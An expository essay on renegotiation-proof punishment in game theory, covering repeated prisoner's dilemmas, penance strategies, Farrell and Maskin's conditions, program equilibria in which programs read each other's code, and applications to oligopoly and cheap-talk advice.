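# Renegotiation-proof punishment in programs that can be rewritten

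## Punishment in repeated games and in programs that read each other

In game theory, a punishment is renegotiation-proof if the players would not agree to cancel it when the time came to carry it out. The idea comes from economists' work in the 1980s on repeated games, in which the threat of future retaliation holds players to an agreement. Game theorists also study similar threats in programs that read each other's source code before they act. Such a program can contain a punishment clause, which lowers the counterpart's payoff if the counterpart's code or conduct departs from an agreement. The clause often hurts both sides when it operates, and code is easy to edit, so whether it deters anyone may depend on who can edit it and when.

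*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that such models could apply in several settings, including smart contracts, AI agents whose code is open to other agents, and language models acting on human-written prompts. The theory itself does not depend on any of these applications and starts from a two-by-two table.

### Permanent defection as a threat

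In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are used throughout, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 0 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It is also Pareto-dominated, because another outcome is better for both players. Zero is also each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

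Repetition changes the calculation if the players care enough about later rounds. They value a payoff one round from now δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A high δ can represent patience or a high chance that there will be another round. Receiving 2 in every round forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − δ).

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects today gets 3 at once and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, does the same calculation with mutual defection worth 1 instead of 0. The punishment is then milder, so players must be more patient to cooperate, and the threshold rises to 1/2.

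Besides being large enough, the threat must be one the players would carry out. The usual test is subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including those reached only after a violation. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect in every later round. Cooperating in one of those rounds would give a player −1 instead of 0 and would not change later play. So neither player wants to depart from the punishment alone, and the strategies pass the test.

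They pass only because the game has no known last round. If it had one, both players would defect in it, because no later round would remain in which to punish them. Since they would defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, they would also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As Ray observes, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds is to defect throughout.

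### Programs that read each other

A program game makes cooperation possible in a single round. Each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program reads the other's source code and then chooses an action. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave the name "program equilibrium" to a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the construction behind it to Preston McAfee, who described it in 1984, and J. V. Howard, who described it in 1988.

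All three arrived at essentially the same program, called here the match-or-defect program, which cooperates if the other program's code equals its own and otherwise defects. It relies on the fact, which Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program (or the same one) can read and compare.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each copy compares the two texts, finds that they match and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other text, the two no longer match, and player 2's program defects whatever player 1's program does. Player 1 then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. The same holds for player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The argument needs no discount factor because the game is played only once. The clause "otherwise defect" is the punishment,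 and it deters deviation as endless defection did in the repeated game.

For games with more than two players, Tennenholtz's program contains a table of punishments. If player 3's program text differs from the agreed one, every other program looks up its entry for player 3 and plays its part of the joint strategy that holds player 3 to the minimax payoff.

Two match-or-defect programs that differ by one space will defect against each other, so exact matching punishes people who meant to keep the agreement but typed it differently. Barasz and colleagues use programs that search for proofs instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and two FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different languages. Cooper and colleagues instead use programs that simulate their opponents. These designs tolerate more differences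 in wording, but they still depend on a punishment clause. FairBot, for example, defects if it finds no proof.

None of this guarantees cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 0 against a program that always defects. The players still have to settle on the cooperative equilibrium somehow, and this matters for renegotiation.

### The commitment folk theorem

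How much can clauses of this kind achieve? The most complete answer comes from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*. (Folk theorems are results showing that a very wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium; the best known concern repeated games with patient players.)

Their setting has two players, a finite number of actions, and payoffs that both players know. Before play, each player picks a commitment device, which could be a program, a lawyer, or a newspaper advertisement. In one of their examples, a divorce, flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and fight everybody else. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, for the same reason that two match-or-defect programs are an equilibrium.

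The model requires every pair of devices to determine exactly one action for each player, so a device responds to the opponent's device and never to the action that device produces. Devices that responded to actions could make incompatible commitments. For example, if two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. The model also requires commitment to be voluntary. A player may choose an action without committing, and the opponent's device then cannot condition on which action the player chose.

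Under these assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that any such game has a single collection of devices whose equilibria yield every payoff pair that a lottery over the game's outcomes can produce and that gives each player at least the minimax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these pairs include 2 each. They also include 2.5 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2, which comes from an even lottery between mutual cooperation and player 1 defecting alone. Because 0 each is also included, the theorem shows what commitment makes possible but does not imply that players will do well.

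The lotteries are needed because in some games no single outcome makes both players better off than they would be without an agreement. In the paper's fight-or-relinquish example, each player gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. Either player can guarantee at least 2 by fighting, and no single outcome gives both more than 2. In a repeated game, they could take turns getting 10. In a single game, they would want a fair coin to decide who fights, giving each an expected payoff of 5.

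Separate coins can't ensure that exactly one player fights, because sometimes both would and sometimes neither would. The best symmetric option with independent randomisation is for each to fight with probability 5/8, which gives each an expected payoff of 3⅛. Tennenholtz's result covers only payoffs that independent randomisation can reach, because his programs randomise independently when they run. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that the devices in Kalai and colleagues' work are deterministic, and the players randomise when they choose them.

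This allows the two players to run a joint lottery without a trusted third party. Each submits a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the two descriptions match, the rule adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. For example, if the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3. This is in the lower half of the range, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. As long as one player draws a number uniformly at random, the result is also uniform whatever the other submits, so neither can bias the lottery.

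If the descriptions differ, both fall-back actions take effect, and each player has picked a fall-back that holds the other to the minimax payoff. In this game the fall-back is to fight, so a player who departs from the agreed lottery can expect at most 2 instead of 5. The fall-back is again the punishment clause, and the theorem depends entirely on it.

It depends just as much on the devices running as submitted, because Player 2, after losing the draw, would get 2 instead of 0 by fighting anyway.

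### Two doubts about a threat

A market game that Ray takes from the economist Dilip Abreu illustrates two different reasons to doubt that a player will carry out a threat. Two firms each choose low, medium or high output, and each earns 10 if both choose low. Firm 2 threatens to produce high output if firm 1 breaks an agreement to keep output low. The threat is severe because firm 1's best reply to high output is low output, which earns it 0.

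But when firm 2 has to act, with firm 1 producing low, high output earns it only 7, while medium would earn it 15. In a single game, firm 2 would like to back out, and it needs nobody's consent to do so. This is the problem of credibility. In a repeated game, subgame perfection rules out threats that a player would abandon in this way. In a program game, the owner has no further decision to make once the program runs as submitted, so a clause can impose a punishment that the owner would never have chosen at the time.

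Renegotiation requires both firms to agree. When firm 1 earns 0 and firm 2 earns 7, both would rather return to low output and earn 10 each. Firm 2 might be willing to carry out its threat rather than give way alone, and still prefer to strike a deal.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raised this second objection against the threat of permanent mutual defection. Under that threat, one defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves both players with 0 in every later round. The threat is credible because neither player can do better by deviating alone, as the check above showed. But both can do better by agreeing to overlook the offence and cooperate again for 2 a round, and the victim has as much reason to propose this as the offender. Farrell and Maskin see an inconsistency in the threat, since players who believe they can sustain cooperation seem to have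 no reason to give it up for good because one of them cheated once.

A player who expects a pardon earns 2 in every round by cooperating, or 3 today and 2 in every round after that by defecting. Defecting therefore gains 1, whatever the value of δ. A δ of at least 1/3 no longer deters defection, because that condition depends on a punishment that the players will cancel.

Farrell and Maskin have a good answer to the objection that players may find it hard to agree on a pardon: the usual theory already assumes successful negotiation. Economists who study repeated games tend to pick out the efficient equilibria, as if the players had talked beforehand and settled on a good one. If talk works that well before the game, it should work after a defection too. Farrell and Maskin therefore require a credible agreement to be weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that the players never jointly prefer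 one of its continuations to another.

The same reasoning applies to programs. Kalai and colleagues concede that, without communication, two parties with many possible contracts to choose from would be unlikely to sign the same one, and they rely on informal talk to coordinate the choice. Match-or-defect programs require even closer coordination, because the players must agree on every character of the text. Players who can do that can probably also agree to change the text.

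Suppose player 2 has submitted the match-or-defect program, player 1 has submitted a program that always defects, and both players have read both programs. If the programs run, each player gets 0. If the players first replaced them with two programs that cooperate, each would get 2. The standard model rules out this swap because players submit their code once and it runs. Outside the model, somebody can usually edit the code. The offender and the punisher would both prefer to delete the punishment clause and cooperate, which raises the question of what stops them.

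## Which punishments survive renegotiation in a repeated game

In a repeated game, the victim of an offence can block a pardon by refusing to agree to it. A victim will refuse if the punishment gives them a higher payoff than forgiveness would. Permanent mutual defection does not survive renegotiation, because it hurts the victim as much as the offender and the victim would rather forgive. Economists have worked out which games have punishments that leave the victim better off than forgiveness would.

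### How a later bargain undoes an earlier one

The harm renegotiation can do is easiest to see in a game with a last round. In lecture notes on renegotiation, Ray has two players play the following game twice.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both players choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing C. Both choosing A is not, because either player could switch to B and get 5 instead of 4. The players can still get 4 each in the first round if they agree to play B in the second round if both played A, and C otherwise. Cheating gains a player 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so the threat deters cheating if δ is at least 1/2.

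Now suppose the players can talk again between the rounds. If one of them has cheated, they can still get either 3 each or 1 each in the second round, and they will choose 3 because nothing they do can change the first round. Both can predict this from the start, so nothing deters them from switching to B in the first round. They end up with 3 each in both rounds, which in the first round is 1 less than each could have had if they were unable to renegotiate.

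A threat can survive renegotiation if the punisher loses nothing by carrying it out. In another of Ray's examples, a lender makes a loan in every period and chooses which of two projects the borrower invests in. Both projects earn the lender the same interest, but one earns the borrower more.

Suppose interest is 10 per cent and a default costs the borrower a fixed penalty of 110. In the last period, the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100, on which 110 is due. One period earlier, the lender can also threaten to insist on the poorer project next time. If this would cost the borrower 11, a default costs 121 in total, and the lender can safely lend 110. After a default, the borrower would like to cancel the threat, but the lender has no reason to agree.

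The threat fails once carrying it out would cost the lender money. Suppose the poorer project can absorb a loan of at most 105. If the lender insisted on that project in the next-to-last period, it would lend 105 instead of 110 and lose some interest. Both sides would prefer to forget the default, so three periods before the end the lender can again lend only 100. In a longer game the loans alternate between 100 and 110. As Ray observes, cooperation can break down periodically even though nobody has broken the agreement.

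### The definition

Farrell and Maskin's weak renegotiation-proofness applies this idea to games without a last round. A subgame-perfect equilibrium specifies what the players will do after every possible history, and each of these continuations gives a pair of payoffs. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation gives both players strictly more than another does. An equilibrium that uses permanent mutual defection as a punishment fails this test because one continuation gives each player 2 and another gives each player 0.

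Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same definition, which they call internal consistency.

Farrell and Maskin present weak renegotiation-proofness as a compromise about how much the past can matter. If earlier conduct had no effect on later play, no threat would be possible. Subgame perfection allows the past to have a large effect, since it can lead players into a continuation that they both dislike. Weak renegotiation-proofness lets the past determine which player does better, but rules out any continuation that is worse for both players than another part of their own agreement.

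The definition is weak because it compares an equilibrium only with its own continuations. Defecting in every round, whatever has happened, satisfies the definition because this equilibrium has only one continuation, so the players have no better one to switch to. Stricter definitions also compare an equilibrium with other equilibria. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definition suits games with three or more players, in which a smaller group could renegotiate without the rest.

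### Making the offender pay the victim

In the prisoner's dilemma, players can replace permanent defection with penance. After player 1 cheats, player 1 cooperates for one round while player 2 defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If player 1 defects instead of doing penance, the penance starts again in the next round. If player 2 fails to defect, player 2 must do a round of penance.

It helps to express payoffs as averages per round by multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ. Getting 2 in every round is then worth 2. The current round has weight 1 − δ in this average, and all later rounds together have weight δ.

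During penance the offender gets −1 and the victim gets 3. Afterwards each gets 2 a round. The offender's continuation payoff is therefore −(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3δ − 1, and the victim's is 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3 − δ.

| | Player 1's continuation payoff | Player 2's continuation payoff | Both, at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owes penance | 2 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 owes penance | 3δ − 1 | 3 − δ | 0.5, 2.5 |
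| Player 2 owes penance | 3 − δ | 3δ − 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |

The threat works only if nobody gains by cheating. A player who cheats gets 3 now and then owes penance, for an overall payoff of 3(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1). This is no more than the 2 from cooperating when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.5, for example, cheating yields 1.75.

The offender must also be willing to submit. Submitting is worth 3δ − 1. An offender who defects instead gets 0 in this round and faces the same penance in the next, so defecting is worth δ(3δ − 1). Submitting is at least as good if 3δ − 1 ≥ 0, which again requires δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.5, the offender gets 0.5 by submitting and 0.25 by delaying a round.

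The victim has no such difficulty. A victim who cooperates instead of punishing gets 2 rather than 3 in this round, and then has to do penance. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.25 and punishing is worth 2.5. Even if cooperating had no later consequences, it would be worth only 2.

So the offender can ask for a pardon, but the victim will refuse. At δ = 0.5, an immediate return to cooperation would raise the offender's payoff from 0.5 to 2 and lower the victim's from 2.5 to 2. No other arrangement would be better for both, because with the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, the victim can get more than 2.5 only if the offender gets less than 0.5.

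The threshold of 1/3 is the same as for permanent defection. At δ = 1/3, one round of penance leaves the offender with an average payoff of 0, so it is as harsh as defecting forever. No punishment can be harsher, because a player can always secure 0 by defecting. More patient players could agree on a longer penance. At δ = 0.9, an offender would submit to up to ten rounds.

In 1983, Farrell conjectured that only repeated defection could survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme proved in a 1986 discussion paper that renegotiation eliminates no outcome if the players are patient enough, because the punisher can always profit from punishing. A review of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction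 and confirmed that mutual cooperation requires the same discount factors with renegotiation as without it.

### The general condition

Penance works in the prisoner's dilemma because a single pair of actions hurts the offender and rewards the victim. Farrell and Maskin's main theorem shows that an agreement in any two-player game can survive renegotiation only if a similar pair of actions exists.

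Suppose the players have agreed on average payoffs v₁ and v₂, each above the minimax payoff. To punish player i, they play a pair of actions aⁱ, which specifies what the offender i and the other player j each do. Let gⱼ(aⁱ) be what player j gets from this pair. Let cᵢ(aⁱ) be the most that player i could get by choosing any action at all while j keeps to the punishment. The agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof for all δ close enough to 1 if each player i has a punishment pair for which

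cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

The offender must get less than the agreed payoff even with a best reply to the punishment, and the punisher must get at least the agreed payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the action pair that punishes player 1 is "player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects". Player 1 can get at most 0 when player 2 defects, and player 2 gets 3 if player 1 cooperates. Mutual defection also holds player 1 to 0, but it gives player 2 only 0, less than the agreed 2.

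To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose the players punish an offender by playing aⁱ for enough rounds to outweigh the gain from cheating once, and then return to the agreement. For very patient players, a fixed number of bad rounds lowers the offender's average payoff only slightly, so the average stays above cᵢ(aⁱ). The offender therefore prefers to accept the punishment, since resisting would bring at most cᵢ(aⁱ) for a round and restart the punishment.

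The punisher gets at least vⱼ throughout and has no reason to stop. While player 1 is being punished, player 1 gets less than v₁ and player 2 gets at least v₂. The reverse holds while player 2 is being punished. Any switch to another part of the agreement that helps one player therefore fails to help the other, so they never both want to switch.

The condition is also almost necessary. Take any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium and find the continuation that is worst for player 1. If several are equally bad, take the one that is best for player 2. In the first round of that continuation, no reply can give player 1 more than the whole continuation is worth to them. Otherwise player 1 could deviate to get that higher payoff, and whatever followed could be no worse than the original continuation. So player 1's best reply gives at most v₁.

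Player 2 must get at least v₂ from this continuation, or both players would want to go back to the original agreement. Player 2 must also get at least v₂ in its first round. If the reward came only later, the later part would be better for player 2 than the continuation as a whole. It would then have to be no better for player 1, or both players would want to skip ahead to it. But that would make it another worst continuation for player 1, and one that player 2 preferred, which contradicts how the first one was chosen. The punisher therefore can't accept a loss now in return for compensation later. The theorem's necessary condition differs from its sufficient condition only in allowing cᵢ(aⁱ) to equal vᵢ.

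### A gap in the proof

Nearly thirty years later, Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in the proof that the condition is sufficient. The mistake concerns agreed payoffs that no single pair of actions produces, even when each player randomises. To reach such payoffs, the players have to vary their actions from round to round without ever both preferring to be at a different point in the sequence.

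Farrell and Maskin believed they could always build a suitable sequence from one of the punishment pairs and a second pair in which the players randomise independently. Günther's counterexample is a game in which each player has two actions.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1: down | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the agreed payoffs are 2.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, a joint lottery can produce them by choosing (2, 2) with probability 1/2 and (4, 0) with probability 3/8. Players who randomise independently cannot produce them, because they reach the outcomes worth (0, 0) too often. Günther found punishment pairs that satisfy the theorem's condition but do not allow the construction in the original proof. A shared lottery, like the one Kalai and colleagues' players run without a trusted third party, would make this step of the proof trivial.

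Günther repaired the proof by alternating between two other pairs of actions and changing the punishment to match. He concluded that the theorem's condition could stand as written. In a later version, *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018) found that the sufficient condition had to be slightly stricter. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) explain in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that the stricter condition requires the punisher to get strictly more than the agreed payoff in at least one of the two punishments.

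This doesn't affect the penance example. The players can get 2 each with a single pair of actions, so the original proof applies, and in any case the punisher gets 3.

### Where renegotiation limits cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to renegotiation-proof punishment. Farrell and Maskin point out that the victim can hold an offender to the minimax payoff while earning more than under any agreement the offender would accept. In many other games, the harshest punishments also hurt the punisher, so players have to use milder ones.

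One example is a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce (Cournot competition). Production costs nothing, and the price is 2 minus total output. The firms earn the most by producing 1 unit between them, which gives a total profit of 1 to divide. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any division that gave both something, because each could threaten to produce 2 units and drive the price to 0 if the other cheated.

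Producing 2 units also leaves the punisher with nothing, so that threat does not survive renegotiation, but a milder one does. Suppose the firms have agreed to split the profit equally, earning 0.5 each. After firm 1 cheats, it produces nothing for a while, and firm 2 sells 1.5 units at a price of 0.5, earning 0.75 per round. If firm 1 broke the agreement again by producing during its punishment, it could earn at most about 0.06 in that round.

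This becomes harder as firm 1's share shrinks, because firm 2 then has a larger profit to protect while it punishes. If firm 1's share is v₁, firm 2 must still earn 1 − v₁, so it can produce at most 1 + √v₁. Firm 1's best reply then earns (1 − √v₁)²/4, which is below v₁ only if v₁ > 1/9. At exactly 1/9, firm 2 could produce 4/3 units and earn 8/9, but firm 1 could still earn its full share of 1/9 by breaking its punishment, so the punishment would not deter it. Full collusion therefore survives renegotiation only if each firm gets more than 1/9 of the profit.

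If the firms instead require total profit to stay at its maximum even during a punishment, firm 2 can produce only 1 unit. Firm 1's best reply then earns 1/4, and each firm needs more than a quarter of the profit.

Firms that compete on price (Bertrand competition) face a tighter limit. The cheaper firm takes the whole market, so if firm 2 punishes firm 1 by charging a known price, firm 1 can charge slightly less and earn almost exactly what firm 2 would have earned. The offender's best reply is therefore worth at least as much as the punisher's profit, so the theorem's condition requires firm 1's agreed profit to be larger than firm 2's. Punishing firm 2 requires the reverse. With fixed prices, no profitable agreement can satisfy both requirements.

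The punisher can avoid this by choosing its price at random, so that the offender does not know what price to undercut. Farrell and Maskin find the price distribution that earns the punisher the most while holding the offender's expected profit to a chosen level π. The punisher then earns π(1 − ln π). With full collusion, each firm's share v of the profit must satisfy v(2 − ln v) > 1, so each firm needs more than about 0.318 of the profit, compared with a ninth when firms choose quantities.

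The result for fixed prices depends on firms being able to undercut each other by arbitrarily small amounts. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) shows that when prices come in discrete steps, weak renegotiation-proofness eliminates no relevant subgame-perfect outcome. With the same demand as before, suppose the firms share the profit equally and prices move in steps of 0.01. A punisher that charges 0.30 earns 0.51, while an offender that undercuts it at 0.29 earns about 0.496. The punisher earns more than the agreed 0.5 and the offender earns less, so even a fixed price works as a punishment.

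In Farrell and Maskin's advertising example, the limit on each firm's share comes from how much a victim can earn while punishing. Two firms can earn 3 between them if one advertises heavily and the other lightly, and they can take turns as the heavy advertiser. A firm can also run "dirty" advertising, which earns it 2 and costs the rival 2 if the rival is advertising heavily. An offender can therefore accept punishment by advertising heavily while the victim runs dirty advertising. A victim whose agreed average was above 2 would earn less by switching to this punishment, and no other punishment would both pay it enough and keep the offender's earnings low enough. So neither firm can have an agreed average above 2 out of the 3.

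Renegotiation is most damaging in a modified version of stone-scissors-paper. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same action. In the one-shot equilibrium, each player picks every action with probability 1/3 and expects 1/3. Patient players could get about 1/2 each by taking turns to win, if they had a threat to enforce the arrangement.

No punishment survives renegotiation in games where each action is beaten by exactly one other. Suppose player 2 is meant to punish player 1. Player 1 can reply with the action that beats player 2's most likely action, and so wins with at least the probability that player 2 chooses it. Player 2 has only one action that beats this reply, and so wins with at most that same probability. The offender can therefore always do at least as well as the punisher.

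Player 1's agreed payoff must therefore be at least as high as player 2's, and the same argument with the players swapped shows that the two are equal. This holds for every continuation of the agreement. If one continuation gave both players more than another, both would prefer it. All continuations must therefore be worth the same, so cheating has no consequences and the players can get only their one-shot payoff of 1/3.

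This complete failure is a special case. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has at least one efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof for patient players. Arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs of the stone-scissors-paper game are enough to create one. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the efficient agreement is fair, and the surviving agreements may exclude some divisions that players could otherwise have chosen, as the two markets show.

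### When the threat is to stop listening

Kivinen and Kuzmics apply the same condition to advice. In their main example, an official advises a politician on a new decision in every round. Only the official knows the facts at the time, but the truth comes out afterwards. The advice is "cheap talk", which means that messages bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. The natural threat is to ignore the official forever after a single lie. Like permanent defection, this punishment hurts both of them, so both would rather start talking again.

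Suppose the politician must approve or reject a project, and two projects in three are bad. The politician gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, while the official gets 1 whenever the politician approves. If the official is honest and the politician follows the advice, the politician averages 1 and the official averages 1/3. If the politician ignores the advice and rejects everything, the politician averages 2/3 and the official gets 0.

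Patient players can sustain full honesty with the politician averaging 1, but only if they can't renegotiate. If they can, the politician must still average 1 while punishing the official, which requires hearing the truth and acting on it. The politician was already doing this before the lie, so it doesn't punish the official. With no other punishment, the official can recommend every project and get 1 each time.

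The politician has to give up some payoff to make a punishment possible. Suppose the official is always honest, and the politician follows the advice with probability 3/4 and approves regardless with probability 1/4. The politician then averages 5/6 and the official averages 1/2. To punish a lie, the politician can follow the advice half the time and reject regardless the other half, which still gives the politician 5/6 if the official is honest. The official's best reply is to recommend every project, which gives the official 1/2.

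That is exactly what the official had under the agreement, so the punishment stops working at 5/6. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that efficient agreements in this example can give the politician any payoff between 2/3 and 5/6, but not 5/6 itself. To keep the official honest, the politician has to approve some projects that both of them know to be bad.

They prove more generally that, in repeated games of this kind, the decision-maker's payoff must stay a fixed amount below what full honesty would provide, however patient the players are. The proof requires that the decision-maker has a different best action in each state of the world, and that the expert would sometimes like to mislead. It also assumes that each player can see afterwards how the other chose, including any randomisation. The main result still holds if the players see only the true state, the message and the action.

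The effect of renegotiation also depends on how far the expert's and decision-maker's interests diverge. In one version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker loses the square of the distance between the action and the state. The expert always wants the action to be higher than the decision-maker does by a fixed amount, the bias. Without renegotiation, patient players can sustain full honesty and a loss of 0 whatever the bias. With renegotiation, the decision-maker's smallest possible loss rises with the bias, but only to about 0.017, compared with about 0.083 with no advice.

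Kivinen and Kuzmics also construct a game in which the decision-maker can keep the expert fully honest. In each state, two actions are equally good for the decision-maker, but one is much worse for the expert. If the expert lies, the decision-maker loses nothing by switching to the actions that hurt the expert, and so has no reason to agree to a pardon.

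## Rival accounts of renegotiation and what people do in experiments

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares an agreement only with itself, and economists have criticised it for two reasons. It may be too weak, because players about to carry out a punishment could switch to a better agreement that was never part of their plan. It may also be too strong, because it assumes that players who could both gain from a new deal always reach one. The alternative accounts differ on which punishments survive renegotiation, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

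Besides permanent defection and penance, a third punishment helps to distinguish the rival accounts of renegotiation. After an offence, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation. At δ = 0.5, the continuation payoffs after player 1 cheats are as follows.

| Punishment | Player 1 (offender) | Player 2 (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent mutual defection | 0 | 0 |
| One round of mutual defection | 1 | 1 |
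| One round of penance | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Each of these punishments would deter cheating if the players carried it out, though one round of mutual defection would only just do so. With that punishment, cheating brings 3 now and a continuation worth 1, an average of 2, which is no more than cooperation brings. Only penance is weakly renegotiation-proof, because both players would get more from returning to cooperation immediately than from either form of mutual defection.

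### Better agreements elsewhere

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another equilibrium that passes the weak test. Always defecting, whatever the other player does, passes the weak test. It fails the strong test once δ reaches 1/3, because the players could switch to cooperation backed by penance and get 2 each. Permanent defection used as a punishment fails even the weak test. Penance passes both tests because no available outcome is better for both the offender and the victim.

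In the market where firms choose quantities, the stronger test rules out punishments that lower total profit, so full collusion requires each firm to get more than a quarter of the profit instead of a ninth.

In the market where firms choose prices, patient firms have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Suppose two firms split a total profit of 1 equally. To punish firm 1, firm 2 has to randomise its price, which sometimes means selling too cheaply. If firm 2 limits firm 1 to a profit of 0.4 from its best reply, firm 2 earns about 0.77 while firm 1 earns nothing, so together they lose almost a quarter of the profit in each round of punishment. If those rounds have a combined weight of 10 per cent in the average, firm 1's continuation payoff is 0.45 and firm 2's is about 0.527. Both would rather share the full profit 0.46 to 0.54, and that split is weakly renegotiation-proof. Farrell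 and Maskin report that every other agreement has the same kind of problem.

A punishment can survive renegotiation even if it is wasteful. In one advertising game, a victim can earn 2 by running dirty advertising while the offender loses 2. Together they earn 0 in that round, though they could have earned 3. The punishment survives because the victim would prefer a new agreement only if it gave them more than 2, and no weakly renegotiation-proof agreement does.

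Farrell and Maskin concede that the strong test may reject too many agreements. It rejects an agreement because the players would prefer another one, whether or not that other agreement would itself survive. Baliga and Evans (2000) make the same objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*.

Bernheim and Ray's answer is to test rival sets of agreements against each other. One set beats another if some equilibrium in the first gives both players more than some equilibrium in the second. A set is consistent if it can beat every set that beats it, either directly or through a chain of other sets. A consistent set always exists, but the behaviour it contains can be odd. Farrell and Maskin report that for some payoffs and intermediate values of δ in the prisoner's dilemma, the only consistent behaviour is cyclic.

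### Whether a milder punishment would do

Players who pardon one offence should expect to pardon the next. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, therefore defines renegotiation-proofness so that players will not switch to an agreement if, after some later history, they would all want to make the same switch again.

If an agreement punishes cheating with one round of mutual defection, then after player 1 cheats, both players would like to skip that round and restart the agreement. But the restarted agreement relies on the same punishment, which they would also want to skip after the next offence. A player who foresees this has no reason to expect cooperation after the pardon, so the pardon is not a credible offer.

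Pearce therefore allows punishments that hurt both players, within a limit. In Farrell and Maskin's summary, no continuation may be worse for both players than the worst continuation of some other self-enforcing agreement. Permanent defection fails this test because it leaves both players with 0, while the agreement with one round of mutual defection never leaves either with less than 1. One round of mutual defection passes at δ = 0.5 because no self-enforcing agreement can keep both players above 1 after every history. If it did, a cooperating player would be sure of more than 1 after cheating, and so would cheat. Penance also passes, because nothing is better for both players.

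Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, go further and let one player object alone. They study symmetric games and assume that the players have equal bargaining power. A player can object to a low continuation payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement never leaves any player with a payoff that low.

This reverses the weak test's results. An offender facing penance expects 0.5, and can point to the agreement in which nobody ever gets less than 1. So at δ = 0.5 penance fails and one round of mutual defection passes. Abreu and colleagues prove that, when players observe each other's actions perfectly and under some modest further assumptions, their solutions treat the players alike after every history, even when only one of them cheated.

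The disagreement is about whether the victim may refuse a new agreement. A victim who expects 2.5 from penance has no reason to accept an agreement worth 1, however reasonable the offender's complaint. Where a change needs both players' consent, Farrell and Maskin's treatment of penance seems to fit better. Abreu and colleagues' account suits players who regard equal treatment as part of any deal worth keeping.

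### Paying for a pardon

A victim might still agree to cancel penance in exchange for money. At δ = 0.5, cancelling it raises the offender's payoff by 1.5 and lowers the victim's by 0.5, so any payment worth between those amounts leaves both better off. Penance is therefore less protected against renegotiation when players can pay each other.

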